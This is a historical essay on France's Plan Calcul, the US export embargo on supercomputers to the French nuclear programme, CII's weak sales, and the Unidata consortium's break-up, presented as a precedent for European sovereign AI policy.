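# The Plan Calcul and Unidata as precedents for European sovereign AI

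## Dependence on American computers: the sale of Bull and the refused supercomputers

In July 1966 the French government launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to create a nationally owned computer industry. The company the government chose, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), never won much of the market. In 1973 CII combined its computer business with those of Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands to form Unidata. France withdrew in 1975, and the venture broke up.

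The episode is being discussed again because of "sovereign AI", meaning AI models, computing power and chips that a country or the EU can use without another government's permission. Some writers cite it as a warning that state-backed European AI will fail in the same way, and others as evidence that refusing to export technology creates foreign rivals. The second argument rests on events between 1964 and 1966, when France's leading computer maker came under American control and the US government stopped French nuclear scientists from buying the fastest American machines.

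### IBM and the mainframe

In the 1960s the computer industry made most of its money from mainframes, large central computers that each served a whole organisation, handling work such as a bank's accounts or an airline's bookings. Most customers rented them by the month. The manufacturer therefore paid for each machine at the start and earned the money back over several years, so a firm with a full order book could still run out of cash. IBM had enough capital to work this way, but most of its competitors did not. In 1966 IBM held about 70% of the French market, while Bull, by then controlled by the American company General Electric, held about 15%.

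IBM raised the cost of competing in April 1964, when it announced the System/360. Until then, a customer who outgrew one computer usually had to rewrite its programs for the next. The 360 was a family of machines, from small to very large, that ran the same programs, so a customer could start with a small one and move up. The more software it wrote for the family, the more it would cost to switch to another manufacturer. One good computer was no longer enough for a rival, which now needed a whole range, with the disks, printers and operating software to match. Historians usually put IBM's spending on the 360 at about $5 billion, far more than any European computer firm could raise.

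### The Bull affair

Compagnie des Machines Bull had made punched-card equipment in Paris since the 1930s and was IBM's main French competitor. It got into trouble around 1960. Its ambitious large computer, the Gamma 60, could work on several tasks at once, but it was hard to program and only about twenty customers took one. Meanwhile, customers were leaving Bull's punched-card machines, its main source of income, for IBM's small 1401 computer. Bull had to develop new products while financing a growing stock of machines rented to customers, largely on borrowed money, and by the end of 1963 it needed a new investor to survive.

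General Electric offered to buy a minority stake in Bull, but the French government turned it down in February 1964. The finance minister was Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who twelve years later, as president, would ask Washington for a computer. Ministers tried instead to arrange a French rescue with the electrical group CGE, the electronics firm CSF and some banks. These partners could keep Bull going for a while but would not, or could not, pay for a new range of computers to compete with IBM's. By the summer the government had given way, and General Electric took control of Bull's business.

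The takeover put an end to the Gamma 60, according to PATSTEC, the French programme for preserving scientific and technical heritage. PATSTEC also records that some of Bull's staff moved to CAE, a smaller French firm that did computer work connected with the nuclear strike force and later became part of CII. The main consequence for the government was that Bull could no longer play its national role, as Beltran and Griset put it in *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (2006).

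### The refused supercomputers

The American refusals arose from a different dispute, over nuclear weapons. France exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960 and meant to keep its nuclear force under its own command, to which Washington objected. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) begins its chronology of the embargo with the American refusal to transfer a missile guidance system in 1958–59. In August 1963 President Kennedy made all US assistance conditional on France bringing its nuclear policy into line with American atomic energy law and integrating its force into NATO.

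McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, made this a written rule on 20 April 1964, thirteen days after IBM announced the System/360. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), or NSAM 294, required agencies to prevent sales, exchanges of information and joint research that were reasonably likely to help France build nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them. Agencies were to deny help that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort. They were also to deny help that would identify the United States as a major supplier or collaborator, even if it had little technical value. Ordinary cooperation outside strategic weapons was to continue, and the memorandum does not mention computers.

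Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had to apply this test in the winter of 1964–65, when the French wanted 63 kilograms of enriched uranium and two American computers. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* supported the uranium sale, which a 1959 agreement covered. Refusing it would cause the French "only minor technical inconvenience", and Paris would see the refusal as a broken promise. Rusk found the computers harder to decide because no agreement between governments protected those sales. He had to weigh whether blocking them would hold back the French programme enough to justify interfering in private trade, and how far selling either machine would make the United States look like a partner in the French bomb. He made no recommendation on the computers and asked for more time.

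The dispute centred on the Control Data 6600, the fastest computer in the world from 1964 until the end of the decade. Its maker was a small Minnesota company that had overtaken IBM at the top of the market. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which has a civil side and a division that designs nuclear weapons, wanted one. Selling it abroad required an export licence, which the US government refused.

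Mounier-Kuhn dates Washington's refusal to May 1965, while Beltran and Griset date it to May 1966. Rusk's letter makes the earlier date quite believable, since two computer sales were already awaiting a decision some months before. But the CEA was still dealing with the problem a year later. Kuo's *Plan Calcul* (2022) cites a paper of 26 April 1966 setting out the CEA's position on computers. Perhaps Washington refused in both years, or refused once and the news broke during the row over France's withdrawal from NATO's integrated command. One of the sources may also have the year wrong, since both give May. The licence decision itself would settle the date.

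The two governments reached a compromise in October 1966, in an exchange of letters between Michel Debré, the French finance minister, and Henry Fowler, the US Treasury secretary. The CEA's civil side could buy the computers, and according to Mounier-Kuhn it received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and a large IBM 360/91 in 1968. The ban stayed in force for the weapons division. Fowler defended this partly by citing the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, whose members may not encourage or take part in nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where France was still testing. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, two American officials who reread the letters in 1975, saw "little basis" for reading the treaty as a ban on computer exports, though they agreed that NSAM 294 had given Fowler's position a strong basis in policy.

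### The effect on the hydrogen bomb

If the refusal was meant to slow the French weapons programme, it seems to have worked, judging by the dates. France took eight and a half years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, on 24 August 1968. The United States had taken a little over seven years, Britain and the Soviet Union four to five at most, and China less than three.

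*The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé 2008), the most detailed inside account, blames the delay mainly on the French state, not on the computers. Pierre Billaud ran Limeil, the laboratory where the CEA designed its weapons, from 1962 to 1966. The Defence Ministry refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research because it wanted simpler warheads sooner, and in May 1963 President de Gaulle confirmed that choice. He changed his mind only when he realised that China might build a hydrogen bomb first, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968 at the latest.

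The laboratory still lacked a workable concept until April 1967, when the engineer Michel Carayol independently arrived at the two-stage principle that American physicists had discovered in 1951. His superiors did little with it until September, when a British scientist passed on a hint that Carayol was right. Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months.

Computing power did matter to this work. Limeil had an IBM Stretch, an American supercomputer of the previous generation, and used it heavily. In June 1965 the head of the fusion group asked for all the available computing time to write a new simulation program, which caused such a row that Billaud removed him. A CDC 6600 would have made that dispute less bitter, and might have let the team discard its bad designs sooner. But Billaud thought the problem was conceptual and that better code would not solve it. Carayol's solution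 came partly from an odd result a colleague noticed in calculations on the existing machines. Carayol wrote the solution down six months before the civil CEA's 6600 arrived.

Billaud lost his post in 1966, during the search for people to blame, and has every reason to defend his team. An American embargo would have been a convenient excuse, which makes his silence about it more telling. The embargo may have delayed the French by some months, but there is little evidence here that it delayed them by years.

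### The CDC 7600 and the exception of 1976

The weapons division kept asking for American supercomputers. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told the French that Washington would look sympathetically on a request for a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600. The Pentagon also indicated that it saw no problem, and the French placed an order through Control Data's French affiliate. But nobody had changed the rules, and when Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975, officials at the State and Commerce departments and the energy agency balked. Their only guidance was NSAM 294 and the Debré–Fowler letters, which both pointed to refusal.

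IBM had also found out. The government had discouraged the company in 1974 from pursuing a computer sale to the same French customer, and IBM's vice-chairman complained in person to the State Department. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had to consider IBM when they set out Kissinger's options. They argued that lifting the ban outright would be a major policy change with no obvious reason behind it, and that a single exception for Control Data would bring a loud protest. They preferred to approve one large computer and let the French choose the maker. Some officials wanted to demand something in return, such as a French signature on the test ban treaty, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought one computer was too little to justify that. Kissinger declined to send the proposal to President Ford at that point, and in November a French official was still asking what had become of the request, according to the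 Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

The following spring, Kissinger came to support an exception. In the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, signed on 15 May 1976, he argued that refusal would now achieve little, because it might slow the French programme "somewhat" but could not stop it. The French could also try to improvise by combining several lesser American computers they already owned. A refusal would offend France just as it was moving towards military cooperation and underground testing. Kissinger wanted to leave NSAM 294 formally unchanged and hold back news of the approval until Giscard's state visit, where it might help win French cooperation on limiting nuclear exports. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford told Giscard on 17 May that there was still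 an internal problem with IBM to sort out, "but I have made the decision". The record of the meeting does not mention delivery.

### Whether the embargo caused the Plan Calcul

There is some truth in the popular story that de Gaulle founded a computer industry because Washington refused him a supercomputer. Beltran and Griset write that the loss of Bull and the need for computing power worthy of a great power hurried the government along, and that the refusal inflamed public opinion shortly before the decision of July 1966. The plan was also close to the nuclear establishment. Its first head, Robert Galley, came from the CEA's uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, and Kuo cites a secret report of February 1966 on computers and the weapons programmes.

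The disputed date affects how much the refusal could have influenced French planning. Kuo's archival references include a confidential note of 8 June 1965 on the conditions for developing a computer industry, a report on the industry from December 1965, and proposals from French manufacturers in February and March 1966. If Washington refused the licence in May 1965, it did so just before most of this work and could have helped to set it off. If it refused in May 1966, the planning was nearly complete and the refusal can only have added urgency. The Bull affair came before either date. Ministers were already struggling to keep a French computer maker in February 1964, two months before NSAM 294 was issued.

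The plan's goals are better evidence of its motives than the dates are. A government reacting mainly to the loss of a supercomputer would presumably have put a supercomputer first. Mounier-Kuhn says the plan aimed to build medium-sized computers for business administration, which was IBM's market and had been Bull's. He calls the P4, the large scientific machine that might have filled the gap, "very vague". Officials were discussing a "very large computer" by 2 May 1966 and still had a classified file on the P4 in December 1967, but France set the project aside. The next model down, the P3, became CII's Iris 80, which Mounier-Kuhn ranks with the IBM 360/60, far below a CDC 6600.

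By the time CII was created at the end of 1966, the Debré–Fowler letters had reopened the American market to every major French buyer except the weapons division. French customers made full use of this access. Amouyal (1990), in *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972*, reports that the CEA was for many years IBM's largest customer outside the United States. By Mounier-Kuhn's count, France had 148 large computers of all makes in 1969, more than any other country in Europe.

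Neighbouring governments also supported their computer industries, without an embargo to provoke them. West Germany began subsidies in 1967, and Britain, which had American help with its nuclear weapons, backed the merger that formed its national computer company, ICL, in 1968. Like France, both countries had to compete with IBM. The loss of Bull and IBM's hold on the market are enough to explain why France wanted a computer industry and why it aimed at business machines. The refused licence probably angered the French government and sped up its decision.

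CEA's weapons division had the best reason of any customer to want a French supercomputer, but it turned to Bull only in the early 2000s. CEA's *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs* attributes this decision partly to repeated embargoes on American machines.

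## The national champion: what the Plan Calcul built and why CII sold poorly

The Plan Calcul depended on a national champion, a company that a state selects and supports to represent the country in an industry. France also had long experience with the arsenal approach, in which the state is funder, manager and main customer, so products meet its needs rather than the market's. This approach works fairly well for warships and atomic bombs, which have only one buyer, but business computers had thousands of buyers who could compare a French machine with IBM's.

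The US government also paid for much early computer development, but usually through contracts with companies that also sold commercially. In the 1950s the Air Force paid IBM to build the computers for SAGE, its air defence network. Through that work IBM learned to make magnetic-core memory in quantity, which it then used in machines for ordinary customers. Randet, who ran the French electronics laboratory LETI, said in 1998 that the United States has no industry ministry and that the Defense Department serves as an instrument of industrial policy.

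Michel Chauty, a senator who reviewed the programme for the 1972 budget, was repeating official strategy when he wrote that the French government did not want a "public arsenal" making a few specimens that nobody could sell on a competitive market (Chauty, 1971, *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique*). Kuo's *Plan Calcul* argues that France still ended up with such an arsenal.

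### The decision and the money

A report of 13 July 1966, written mainly by the official Pierre Audoin, set out the plan, and a small council of ministers adopted it on 19 July. A new office, the Délégation à l'informatique, ran it with about forty staff. Maurice Allègre succeeded Galley as head of the office in 1968 and stayed until 1974.

Two small companies, CAE and SEA, merged to form CII at the end of 1966. CAE, a subsidiary of the electronics firm CSF and the electrical group CGE, built military computers and bought much of its technology from American firms. SEA, which belonged to the Schneider group, designed inventive machines but preferred to leave volume production to subcontractors. Neither had sold business computers on a scale close to Bull's.

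The first phase ran from 1967 to 1971 under a contract between the state and CII's owners. Its planned cost was over 1 billion francs, including a state subsidy of 460 million francs (a little over $90 million at the 1966 exchange rate). The subsidy was about a fiftieth of what IBM is usually said to have spent on the System/360, but it was not small by European standards. Chauty reports that West Germany promised Siemens 470 million marks (nearly $120 million) in loans and grants over the same five years, and that Britain gave ICL £17 million in research grants over four years and took a 10.5% stake. The wider French programme cost more than the CII subsidy, with a budget line of 219 million francs in 1970 alone.

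### Why the plan excluded Bull

Bull was the obvious candidate for national champion because it had the factories, salesmen and business customers. Mounier-Kuhn, in *Les périphériques, un objet central*, describes a series of improvised plans before 1966. An early one, the Industry Ministry's "4 Axes", put Bull and SEA in the lead and gave the big electronics groups a minor role. The research administration soon replaced it with "Hexagone", led by CSF. The bank Paribas was pressing CSF to take over Bull. Hexagone gave SEA a marginal role and deliberately made French industry a follower of the Americans.

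After General Electric took control of Bull in 1964, the officials concerned no longer considered Bull part of any national solution. Hexagone continued with only CSF and CGE, and the armaments administration was determined to put those two groups in charge of what some already called the Plan Calcul. An American parent could close a French product line or obey an American export ban, and the plan was supposed to protect France from both. But the exclusion was awkward enough that officials wrote a note, which Kuo cites, explaining why they had not chosen Bull-General Electric to lead the plan.

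One drawback was that the state was now paying a new company to compete with Bull as well as IBM for French business customers. The planners still needed some of Bull's products. According to an internal note of early 1968, there was no point in entering the markets for printers and punched-card equipment, because Bull met the demand well.

### The machines

The plan called for a range of computers labelled P0 to P3, from small to large, with the very large P4 left for later. The contract obliged CII to develop six products, four civil and two military. CII could not wait for them, so it began by selling the 10070, a machine designed in California that it built under licence from Scientific Data Systems (SDS). SDS made computers for laboratories and for "real-time" work, where a machine must respond to events as they happen.

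The French designs, sold under the name Iris, came slowly. In November 1971, almost at the end of the five years, Chauty reported that the Iris 50, a medium-sized business computer, had been in service for several months. The smaller Iris 45 was due in early 1972, followed that year by the Iris 60 and Iris 80, the latter of which he called the largest European computer. By then IBM had announced the successor to the 360. Chauty thought that CII's continued growth would depend on private customers. He also thought they wanted something smaller still. CII had developed such a machine, the Mitra 15, outside the plan and with its own money.

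These computers did not form a family like the 360. Chauty lists four operating systems: two that customers were already using, one for the Iris 50 and 60, and one for the Iris 80. Mounier-Kuhn complains that Audoin's official account of the plan never mentions that CII's models were incompatible and wrongly calls them a "range" throughout. The incompatibility mattered a great deal to customers, since anyone who outgrew one CII model might have to rewrite their programs, which the 360 had made unnecessary.

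### Disk drives and chips

The state also tried to create a second champion for peripherals, the printers, disk drives and terminals attached to a computer. Thomson, an electronics group, and the Compagnie des Compteurs, which made meters and tape drives, had asked unsuccessfully to join CII. In October 1966 they formed a joint company, SPERAC, and the state promised it 81.5 million francs over five years.

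According to Mounier-Kuhn, SPERAC's tape drives were obsolete by early 1967, and its first important products, which appeared only in 1969, were either unreliable or unsuited to CII's needs. SPERAC fell back on selling to Romania, while CII imported American peripherals or made them under licence. Salesmen found the link with the Plan Calcul a handicap. Many witnesses told Mounier-Kuhn that the parent companies had used SPERAC to unload loss-making work on the taxpayer. CII absorbed SPERAC in April 1970, at a cost to the public of about 50 million francs.

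Other French peripheral makers did better. The Armed Forces Ministry had contracts with SPERAC's rivals, so it refused to give SPERAC any preference, and the market stayed open. Government tenders and orders from CII drew in several companies, which had to compete for the public money. Competition between Thomson and the smaller SINTRA produced good display screens.

The other supporting programme was for integrated circuits, the chips that were replacing separate transistors. CII needed logic and memory circuits, and the planners did not want to depend on American suppliers for them. The main industrial partner was Sescosem, formed in 1968 when Thomson and CSF merged. According to CPU Shack's *SESCOSEM and the French 6800* (2017), Sescosem combined CSF's semiconductor division with a Thomson division that was itself a joint venture with General Electric. The research went largely to LETI,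 which the CEA set up in Grenoble in 1967.

Randet thinks the best decision of these years was to bet most heavily on MOS circuits, which later became the industry standard, and the worst failure was fast magnetic memory, on which the Americans also wasted fortunes. Sescosem showed little interest in LETI's work, and in 1972 the laboratory created its own manufacturer, EFCIS, with all its capital from the CEA.

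French chip makers never had enough customers at home. A chip factory has high fixed costs and produces a larger share of usable chips as it gains experience, so a firm with high sales volume can undercut smaller rivals. By Chauty's figures, CII was making about 25 computers a month in late 1971, ten of them small. Randet writes that demand from civilian computer makers was driving the chip industry's development in the United States, while CII and its successors were too weak to do the same in France.

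### CII's sales

CII had 9.5% or 11% of the French market in 1970, depending on the figure used, against 58–60% for IBM. Its share of the world market was 0.8%. Its share of the computers already in use was lower, as one would expect for a young company. Chauty gives this breakdown by value for about the start of 1970.

| Users | IBM | Honeywell-Bull | CII | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
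| All French users | 60% | 20% | 6% | 14% |
| Government departments | 55% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| State-owned companies | 47% | 10% | 10% | 33% |

Honeywell-Bull is the name Bull took after Honeywell bought General Electric's computer business, including Bull, in 1970. Chauty also values the machines at 8 billion francs for all of France, with 1.2 billion in government departments and 2 billion in state-owned companies. Combined with his percentages, these totals imply that about two-thirds of CII's computers in France, by value, were in the public sector, and that its share among private users was only about 3%. Because the percentages are rounded, the private share could be anywhere from a little over 2% to about 4.5%, which is still very small, and private business was the market the plan had set out to win.

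In 1970, CII had 130 systems abroad, in fifteen countries. Chauty's list of the company's most important orders in 1971 includes some from West Germany, Italy and Spain, and others from Cuba, Hungary, Romania and Algeria, where governments bought the computers.

### The air-traffic computer

French ministries were supposed to be CII's easiest customers. Each had a computing commission that helped apply a policy of reserving a significant part of government purchases for French manufacturers. But in 1968, when the Transport Ministry was choosing a computer for air traffic control, its officials preferred IBM. The Délégation wanted the order for CII and asked the prime minister to overrule the officials. The papers Kuo cites on the dispute date from May to September.

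Both sides had understandable reasons for refusing to give way. The ministry would have to answer for any computer failure while aircraft were in the air, and CII was less than two years old. The Délégation had to worry about how private companies would view a French computer that the government had rejected.

Air traffic control is real-time work, for which the 10070 had a good pedigree. CII should have been at its most convincing here, but the ministry's officials still wanted IBM. Banks and insurers must have been harder to persuade, because they needed good business software and had already written their programs for IBM machines.

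The preference policy does not seem to have achieved much overall. By 1971 CII machines were in 16.5% of government departments. State-owned companies were outside the commissions' control and largely free to buy what they liked, yet CII had the same 10% share by value there as in the ministries. Its share by number of machines was higher in the state-owned companies, at 19% against 12.5% in the ministries. These companies included the electricity utility, the railways and the big research centres, so CII's machines may have suited their technical work better.

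### Why CII sold poorly

One explanation for CII's poor sales is that the plan chose firms with the wrong experience for its target market. CAE and SEA knew scientific, industrial and military computing, but under the plan they had to sell to accountants. The sales figures fit this explanation well, as does the fact that CII was still adapting the 10070 for business use in 1971. The British case strengthens it, since ICL held nearly 50% of the installed computers in its home country and had inherited many of its customers from punched-card companies. The plan left out Bull, ICL's real French counterpart, which had the right customers and, under American ownership, still had a third of French installations by number in 1970.

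But a newcomer could buy some of the missing skills. Siemens was also an electrical firm with little experience of business computing. According to Boucher's *Informatique non américaine*, it licensed a family of IBM-compatible machines from the American company RCA, so IBM's customers had a way to switch. CII's licence from SDS offered no such compatibility. Siemens had about 12% of installed computers in West Germany, against 8% for CII in France on Chauty's most favourable figure. But Boucher calls Siemens's progress modest, and its computer business made heavy losses.

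IBM's scale is the simplest explanation for CII's poor sales, and it accounts for much of the problem. General Electric gave up computers in 1970 and RCA in 1971, though both were far richer than CII. Even ICL needed a government rescue in 1981. No European subsidy of the period came close to what IBM could spend, so even with better managers and machines, CII would probably still have been a minor company. But IBM's scale does not explain why CII did so much worse in France than ICL did in Britain, since both competed with IBM.

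Another argument is that CII's parent companies would not risk their own money. The SPERAC affair supports this, as does the way CII financed its rentals. Renting out machines drained a growing manufacturer's cash, and Britain and Japan had set up financing companies to help. France did so only in 1971, a year after Chauty had warned about the problem. The new company, Cilomi, bought computers from CII and rented them back to it, and CII rented them to customers. Cilomi's starting capital was just 20 million francs. CII provided half, and banks and a building workers' pension fund provided the rest, so Thomson and CGE put in nothing directly. By contrast, Siemens and Philips treated computers as a long-term investment and covered the losses with profits from their other divisions.

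Kuo argues that the state wanted to avoid an arsenal and still became the plan's funder, entrepreneur and client. There is good evidence that it was funder and entrepreneur. The contract specified the products, and when CII and SPERAC quarrelled over disk drives in 1968, Galley decided between them. The state was also CII's main customer, but a reluctant one. The users in an arsenal get the weapons they asked for, whereas the Transport Ministry was resisting a computer that another part of the government wanted it to have. Most of CII's civil machines were meant for private business, and the public sector bought them because private business did not. The state's drift into these roles therefore looks more like a result of poor sales than their original cause, though it can only have made sales worse, because a company that can appeal to the prime minister has less reason to find out why its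 customers prefer IBM.

In The European Scientist's *Il y a des leçons à tirer du Plan Calcul*, an interview about his memoir, Allègre says the plan was sabotaged and rejects the idea that it failed. He argues that French aerospace and high-speed rail could build on strong existing companies, while computing began almost from nothing and needed many more years of support before it could make a profit. He blames CGE above all. He says its chairman, Ambroise Roux, cared only about damaging Thomson, which had become responsible for CII through its merger with CSF. In his account, this feud gave Valéry Giscard d'Estaing a pretext to stop the plan in 1974, just as Unidata was giving it a European future. The one mistake Allègre admits on his own side is not seeing how badly suited the two groups were to working together.

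He is hardly a neutral witness, but the evidence on the parent companies' behaviour supports him, and five years was a short time to take on IBM. His claim about starting from nothing is weaker, because it holds only if one leaves out Bull, as the planners did. He also says he looked for French firms to make small computers and peripherals alongside CII and never found a serious candidate, but Chauty names Télémécanique, Intertechnique and Logabax as already well placed in small machines in 1971.

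On 2 August 1971 the government signed a new contract extending its support for CII to the end of 1975. Under the official strategy, CII would keep making a full range of business machines rather than specialise in a few products, an approach Chauty thought acceptable only for very small countries. The government also conceded that CII could not survive alone for many more years, however much the state helped, and would have to join a larger group centred in Europe.

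## The European consortium: Unidata's collapse and what survived it

Any group centred in Europe would need Siemens, which was putting more into computers than any other European-owned company on the Continent. According to the Council of Europe's *European Computer Industry* (1970), a consultant's notes on hearings with manufacturers, Siemens was "not particularly enthusiastic about European co-operation" in October 1970 and meant to stay independent. It would accept common standards and wanted European firms to buy each other's peripherals. The consultant thought CII would be easier to work with than Siemens or Philips, whose computer divisions were part of large electrical groups and so were under less pressure to merge.

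An earlier attempt at a consortium had failed. ESRO, the European space research organisation, had encouraged CII, Britain's ICL and three other companies to bid together to supply $10 million of new computers. Early in 1970 the bid won the support of a majority of the member states but not the two-thirds it needed. West Germany voted against it because the machines, unlike those of Siemens, were not compatible with IBM's. The companies then offered a compatible British machine, but ESRO rejected that bid too. It estimated that the consortium's offer would cost $2–3 million more than IBM's over four years, and it doubted that the consortium could deliver on time.

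Siemens had more reason to cooperate after September 1971, when its American licensor, RCA, left the computer industry. IBM was already delivering the System/370, and its competitors needed new ranges to match. If several firms divided the models among themselves, each could offer a full range while designing only part of it. CII and Siemens agreed to work together in early 1972, and Philips joined them in 1973 to form Unidata. Hilger (2008), in *The European Enterprise as a "Fortress"*, describes the venture as a defensive strategy that both the French and West German governments promoted against the American companies.

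### How Unidata worked

Philips designed the smallest computer, the 7.720, at an office in Brussels attached to its Belgian subsidiary MBLE. Siemens took on the 7.730 and 7.750, and CII took on the 7.740 and a large machine known as the X4. Each partner was to sell the whole range in its home country, and they planned to combine their sales companies elsewhere.

A shared document called the Red Book defined the basic instructions that every model in the range had to carry out, such as adding two numbers or reading from a disk, so that the same software could run on all of them. CII's earlier computers had lacked this compatibility. The new machines were also compatible with IBM's, but not with CII's old Iris computers, so CII would have to help existing customers convert their programs or keep supporting two product lines.

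The partners never merged their laboratories, factories or accounts. De Wasseige (2026) recalls in *Témoignage de Ferdinand de Wasseige* that he ran the Philips team of about eleven people who checked that the 7.720 complied with the Red Book. Siemens and CII had teams doing the same job. The three teams met regularly to clear up ambiguities in the text and prepare the tests that a machine had to pass before it went to customers, but they made no joint decisions. He writes that the consortium had no single authority, only three separate entities at every level. Some duplication was unavoidable because each firm had its own computer to test, but the bigger problem was that nobody could settle a serious disagreement.

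### The break-up

The first Unidata computers came out in 1974. President Pompidou, who had supported the European strategy, died in April that year, and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing succeeded him in May. Within months the new government closed the Délégation à l'informatique, the office that ran the Plan Calcul. On 12 May 1975 the industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, announced that CII would merge with Honeywell-Bull.

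Chauty set out the terms in another report to the Senate that November. The state and the electrical group CGE would buy 19% of Honeywell-Bull from its American parent and put the shares into Compagnie des Machines Bull, the French holding company that had survived the sale of 1964. The holding company would then own 53% of the merged firm, CII-Honeywell-Bull. A committee would coordinate the firm's products with those of Honeywell's own computer business. Whichever of the two had the larger turnover would have a majority on the committee, which could only make recommendations. If Honeywell sold its computer business, the French shareholders could buy Honeywell's stake in the joint company and keep the right to use its patents.

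The state promised 1.2 billion francs in subsidies over four years and forecast 4 billion francs of public orders. If the orders fell short, the state would pay the company 55% of the missing amount to cover its fixed costs. Chauty also lists 125 million francs for the Honeywell-Bull shares, 765 million to cover CII's accounts until the merger took effect in March 1976, and 250 million to finish the X4. Excluding the orders, the total is 2.34 billion francs (about $550 million). That is five times CII's subsidy under the 1967–71 contract, though inflation accounts for part of the increase.

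Observers disagreed about who had taken over whom. *Time* reported that a French computer firm had fallen to an American one for the second time in two decades. Grosch, the editorial director of the trade paper *Computerworld*, wrote in his column *Checkup Time III* that CII had bought control of Honeywell-Bull, on terms so poor that CII's chief executive resigned in protest. French shareholders held the majority, but the new company depended on Honeywell for much of its technology.

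Unidata ended soon after France withdrew. Philips gave up mainframes. Siemens continued the range under its own name and, from 1978, sold large Fujitsu-made computers at the top end.

### Whether Unidata was already failing

Participants have argued ever since about whether Unidata was already failing or France caused its collapse. Kuo's *Plan Calcul* cites books from both camps. A 1976 book by the journalists Jean-Michel Quatrepoint and Jacques Jublin refers in its subtitle to the plan's "assassination". Jean-Pierre Brulé, who ran the merged company, called his book *L'informatique malade de l'Etat*, roughly "Computing, sick from the state". *Echanges suite à l'interview de Jacques Stern* (Picard, Surleau and colleagues, 2015) contains letters between former engineers who were still arguing about it. One of them, Michel Elie, remembered a reunion in the late 1990s at which everyone had played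 exactly the same part as twenty-five years before.

Jacques Stern, a later chairman of Bull, had prompted the letters by calling Unidata "insane", the work of people who knew nothing about how a company functions. He also admitted he had intervened in favour of the merger with Honeywell-Bull. De Wasseige's account of the three parallel organisations supports Stern's complaint about management, as does Hilger, who uses Unidata as an example of the managerial problems European companies still face. Grosch was already calling Unidata "moribund" in 1975 and partly blamed Siemens's domination.

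CII's losses are harder to interpret. The company needed 765 million francs to get through about fourteen months, and Chauty calls its situation catastrophic. But he blames the government and its officials, not Unidata, for years of commercial mistakes. The merger itself may have caused some of the loss, since customers would hesitate to order from a company about to change hands. The figures show that CII could not go on without a great deal of public money, but they are weak evidence about Unidata. Its computers had been on sale for a year or so at most when d'Ornano made his announcement, which is too short a time to judge a new range.

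The computers themselves seem to have been sound. De Wasseige says that only three faults turned up in the 7.720 and that this let Philips halve its maintenance staff. Siemens thought the range worth continuing. The French government was willing to pay to finish the X4 and have the new company sell it, although it may also have wanted to keep the Toulouse factory busy.

D'Ornano rested much of his case on size. He argued that a computer maker needed about 10% of the world market to be profitable, that CII-Honeywell-Bull would have 11%, and that even a fully integrated European industry would fall short. Honeywell-Bull's representatives had given the Council of Europe the same 10% threshold in 1970, so it was not a neutral estimate. Siemens, by contrast, had said that survival depended less on size than on serving customers it knew well. The 11% is also questionable. CII's share was tiny,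 so the minister was presumably counting Honeywell's American business, which the French company would not own.

Fear of Siemens was a real motive. D'Ornano told the National Assembly that CII would have carried less weight than its partners if it had integrated with Siemens and Philips, and he boasted that the merged French company would be twice the size of its German counterpart. But Honeywell should have raised the same fear, since it was likely to have the majority on the product committee. Honeywell-Bull's advantage was its sales network, which Chauty thought remarkable. CII had never managed to build one, and Unidata offered little help in France, where CII would still have been selling alone.

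The terms of the merger give some support to Allègre's complaint about CGE's feud with Thomson, because CGE ended up as a shareholder. Thomson got rid of a company that was losing money and may have got something in return. Chauty reports that the government was negotiating with Thomson and others over the parts of CII left out of the merger. He also reports an official assurance that possible orders to Thomson for telephone exchanges were unrelated. Giscard had decided in late 1974 to spend more than 100 billion francs on the telephone network over four years, according to *Révolution culturelle à la DGT* (2016), a telecoms official's memoir. A share of that spending would have mattered much more to either group than CII did. The assurance doesn't establish whether there was a deal, but someone evidently suspected one.

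Opinions differ on whether Unidata could have lasted. Léon Surleau, who had worked on CII's operating systems, thinks Airbus could have been the model and calls the withdrawal a monumental error. Philippe Picard replies that nearly all general-purpose computer manufacturers eventually disappeared, and Jacques Printz calls an Airbus of computing a chimera. Unidata also divided its work differently from Airbus. The Airbus partners each built part of the same aircraft, so none could sell it without the others, whereas each Unidata partner designed complete computers and could leave with its own, as Siemens did.

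France ended Unidata when it was badly organised but still working, and there is little evidence that it had collapsed commercially before May 1975. To survive, Unidata would probably have needed a single management and several more years of subsidy, and Siemens would have led it. The French government would not accept that, although it did fund Honeywell-Bull.

### Bull from 1976 to 2026

The merged company never really combined its two workforces. Jean Papadopoulo, another of the letter-writers in Picard and colleagues, describes a "sterile and childish" feud between good engineers on both sides. Bull's staff kept the mainframes, while CII's moved to small computers and networking. Elie says that many of the most creative designers left.

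President Mitterrand's government nationalised the company in 1982, and it became Bull again. It bought Honeywell's computer business in stages, lost heavily in the early 1990s and returned to private ownership over the rest of the decade. The French IT services group Atos bought it in 2014.

By then Bull had found a new speciality in supercomputers, thanks largely to the CEA's weapons division. France stopped nuclear testing in 1996 and had to verify its warheads by simulation. The CEA says the computing power available to its weapons designers grew 500,000-fold in about twenty years, over four generations of machines named Tera. The CEA designed them jointly with a French manufacturer because it wanted permanent and unhindered access to such computers. Printz, otherwise scathing about Bull's management, doubts that anyone else in Europe could have designed the Tera 100.

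This arsenal approach worked because the customer knew what it needed and badly wanted the product. Bull could then sell similar machines to other laboratories. Independence was limited, though, because the Tera 1000-2 used Intel processors. The Plan Calcul deserves little of the credit, since it had excluded Bull and the CEA traces the French revival to the simulation programme of 1996.

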